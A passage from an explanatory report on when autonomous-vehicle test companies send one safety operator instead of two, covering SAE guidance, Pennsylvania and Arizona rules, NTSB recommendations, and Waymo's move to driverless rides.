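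SAE's reasoning gives two separate reasons for a second operator, which are to reduce the driver's workload and to keep the driver attentive. A simpler tablet weakens the workload argument, as Uber claimed in 2017, but doesn't help keep the driver attentive. A company that follows SAE's reasoning would have to address both before sending an operator out alone.

SAE International revised J3018 again in December 2020. The new version, *J3018_202012* (2020), incorporated a best practice from the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium, an industry group, on selecting, training and overseeing test drivers. It covers drivers inside the vehicle but not remote driving, according to SAE International's *Safety-Relevant Guidance for On-Road Testing of Prototype Automated Driving System (ADS)-Operated Vehicles* (2020). It may therefore contain less guidance for a company that moves some of the second operator's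 work to a control room.

Pennsylvania's testing guidance links crew size to speed limits. The state's transport department published it in July 2018 and told the NTSB that the Tempe crash had strongly influenced it. A company that wants to test on roads with speed limits above 25 mph must either put a second operator in the front seat or give a lone operator "enhanced performance driver training", for which it must submit a plan.

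The speed threshold makes sense because a car at 45 mph has more than three times the energy it has at 25 mph and leaves far less time for a warning. Training is a weaker substitute for a second person. The NTSB ruled out Vasquez's driving experience and her knowledge of the ADS as factors in the crash, and being better at emergency braking doesn't help an operator who is looking at a phone. Training did not make people more watchful in Skitka's simulated flights either.

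Pennsylvania's permit was voluntary, but all six companies testing in the state applied for it. In late 2019, all six had two people in their cars. Uber was testing at no more than 25 mph, so having a second person went beyond what the state asked. The companies may have preferred two people anyway, or found a second operator easier to arrange than a training plan that the state had to review.

Other states had less specific rules. The NTSB's list of conditions for a California permit includes a trained operator who actively monitors the car, but not a second operator. Arizona still had no specific requirements for testing with an operator inside, so another company could have tested there in 2019 as Uber had before the crash.

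The NTSB recommended that Arizona make companies submit a plan for managing crashes and inattentive operators, and have experts review it. It also wanted federal regulators to check that companies monitored their operators' engagement. It did not ask regulators to require two operators. This approach would let a company argue that cameras and short shifts can replace the second operator, but it works only if the reviewers ask for evidence of that.

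### How companies decide to send one person

Companies and regulators have used several conditions to decide when one operator is enough:

| Condition for sending one | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Proven software and hardware | Waymo, March 2018 | Operators relax as the car improves |
| Simple logging | Uber, 2017 | It covers only one of the second operator's functions |
| Low speed | Pennsylvania, 2018 | Slow roads can still be busy or monotonous |
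| Extra driver training | Pennsylvania, 2018 | Training may not keep the driver attentive |
| Daytime testing | Waymo, after June 2018 | Drivers can become drowsy by day too |

Waymo soon stopped relying on the last of these, since it reportedly added co-drivers to its day shifts within a few months.

Most of the conditions describe the car, the road or the workload. Only the distinction between day and night directly addresses whether the operator is likely to stay awake, and only crudely. None of the conditions sets a minimum level of attention for a lone operator.

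A company can use attention cameras to test this before changing the crew size. It could assign one or two people at random to similar drives and count how often the driver looks away for too long. Suppose lone drivers trigger an alert once every five hours and drivers with a colleague once every ten. After 200 hours of each, the company would expect about 40 alerts from the lone drivers and 20 from the others, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. Ten cars running eight hours a day could collect the data in five days.

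Everyone might stay alert for that week because the experiment is new, so a longer trial would be better. The company would also have to check whether drivers noticed hazards, since two people absorbed in conversation can both face the road and still miss them. But even a one-week trial would answer a question that Uber apparently did not ask in 2017.

### When nobody sits behind the wheel

Some companies have kept one employee in the car but moved that person out of the driver's seat. For about a year until autumn 2018, the safety drivers in Waymo's most advanced test cars generally sat in the passenger or back seat. The Information reported that Waymo then put them back behind the wheel because of safety concerns, although these cars had the company's most stable software. The employees were on board throughout, although Engadget describes the cars as having operated without safety drivers.

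Pony.ai's 2021 test cars in California and Tesla's 2025 robotaxis in Austin also carried their one employee in the passenger seat.

A lone operator in the passenger seat sits where the second operator would, but has no driver to warn. If the car has a stop button, the operator can halt it directly. But stopping is not always the safest response, and an operator without a steering wheel can't swerve or drive the car out of an intersection. Boredom is also as much a risk in that seat as it is for a lone operator behind the wheel. A car with its only operator in the passenger seat therefore relies more on its software than one with a lone driver.

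Waymo took years to go further. By 2020 its cars had driven more than 20 million miles on public roads, most of them with a trained operator in the driver's seat, according to *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020). Early that year, Waymo said it was providing 1,000 to 2,000 rides a week in the Phoenix area and that 5% to 10% of them, or 50 to 200 a week, had no employee in the car. It opened fully driverless rides to the public that October.

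California requires companies to test light vehicles for at least 50,000 miles with a safety driver before they can go from one operator to none. At Zoox's 2025 takeover rate, a company could complete those miles without a takeover. At an average of 25 mph, its operators might then spend about 2,000 hours at the wheel without having to act.
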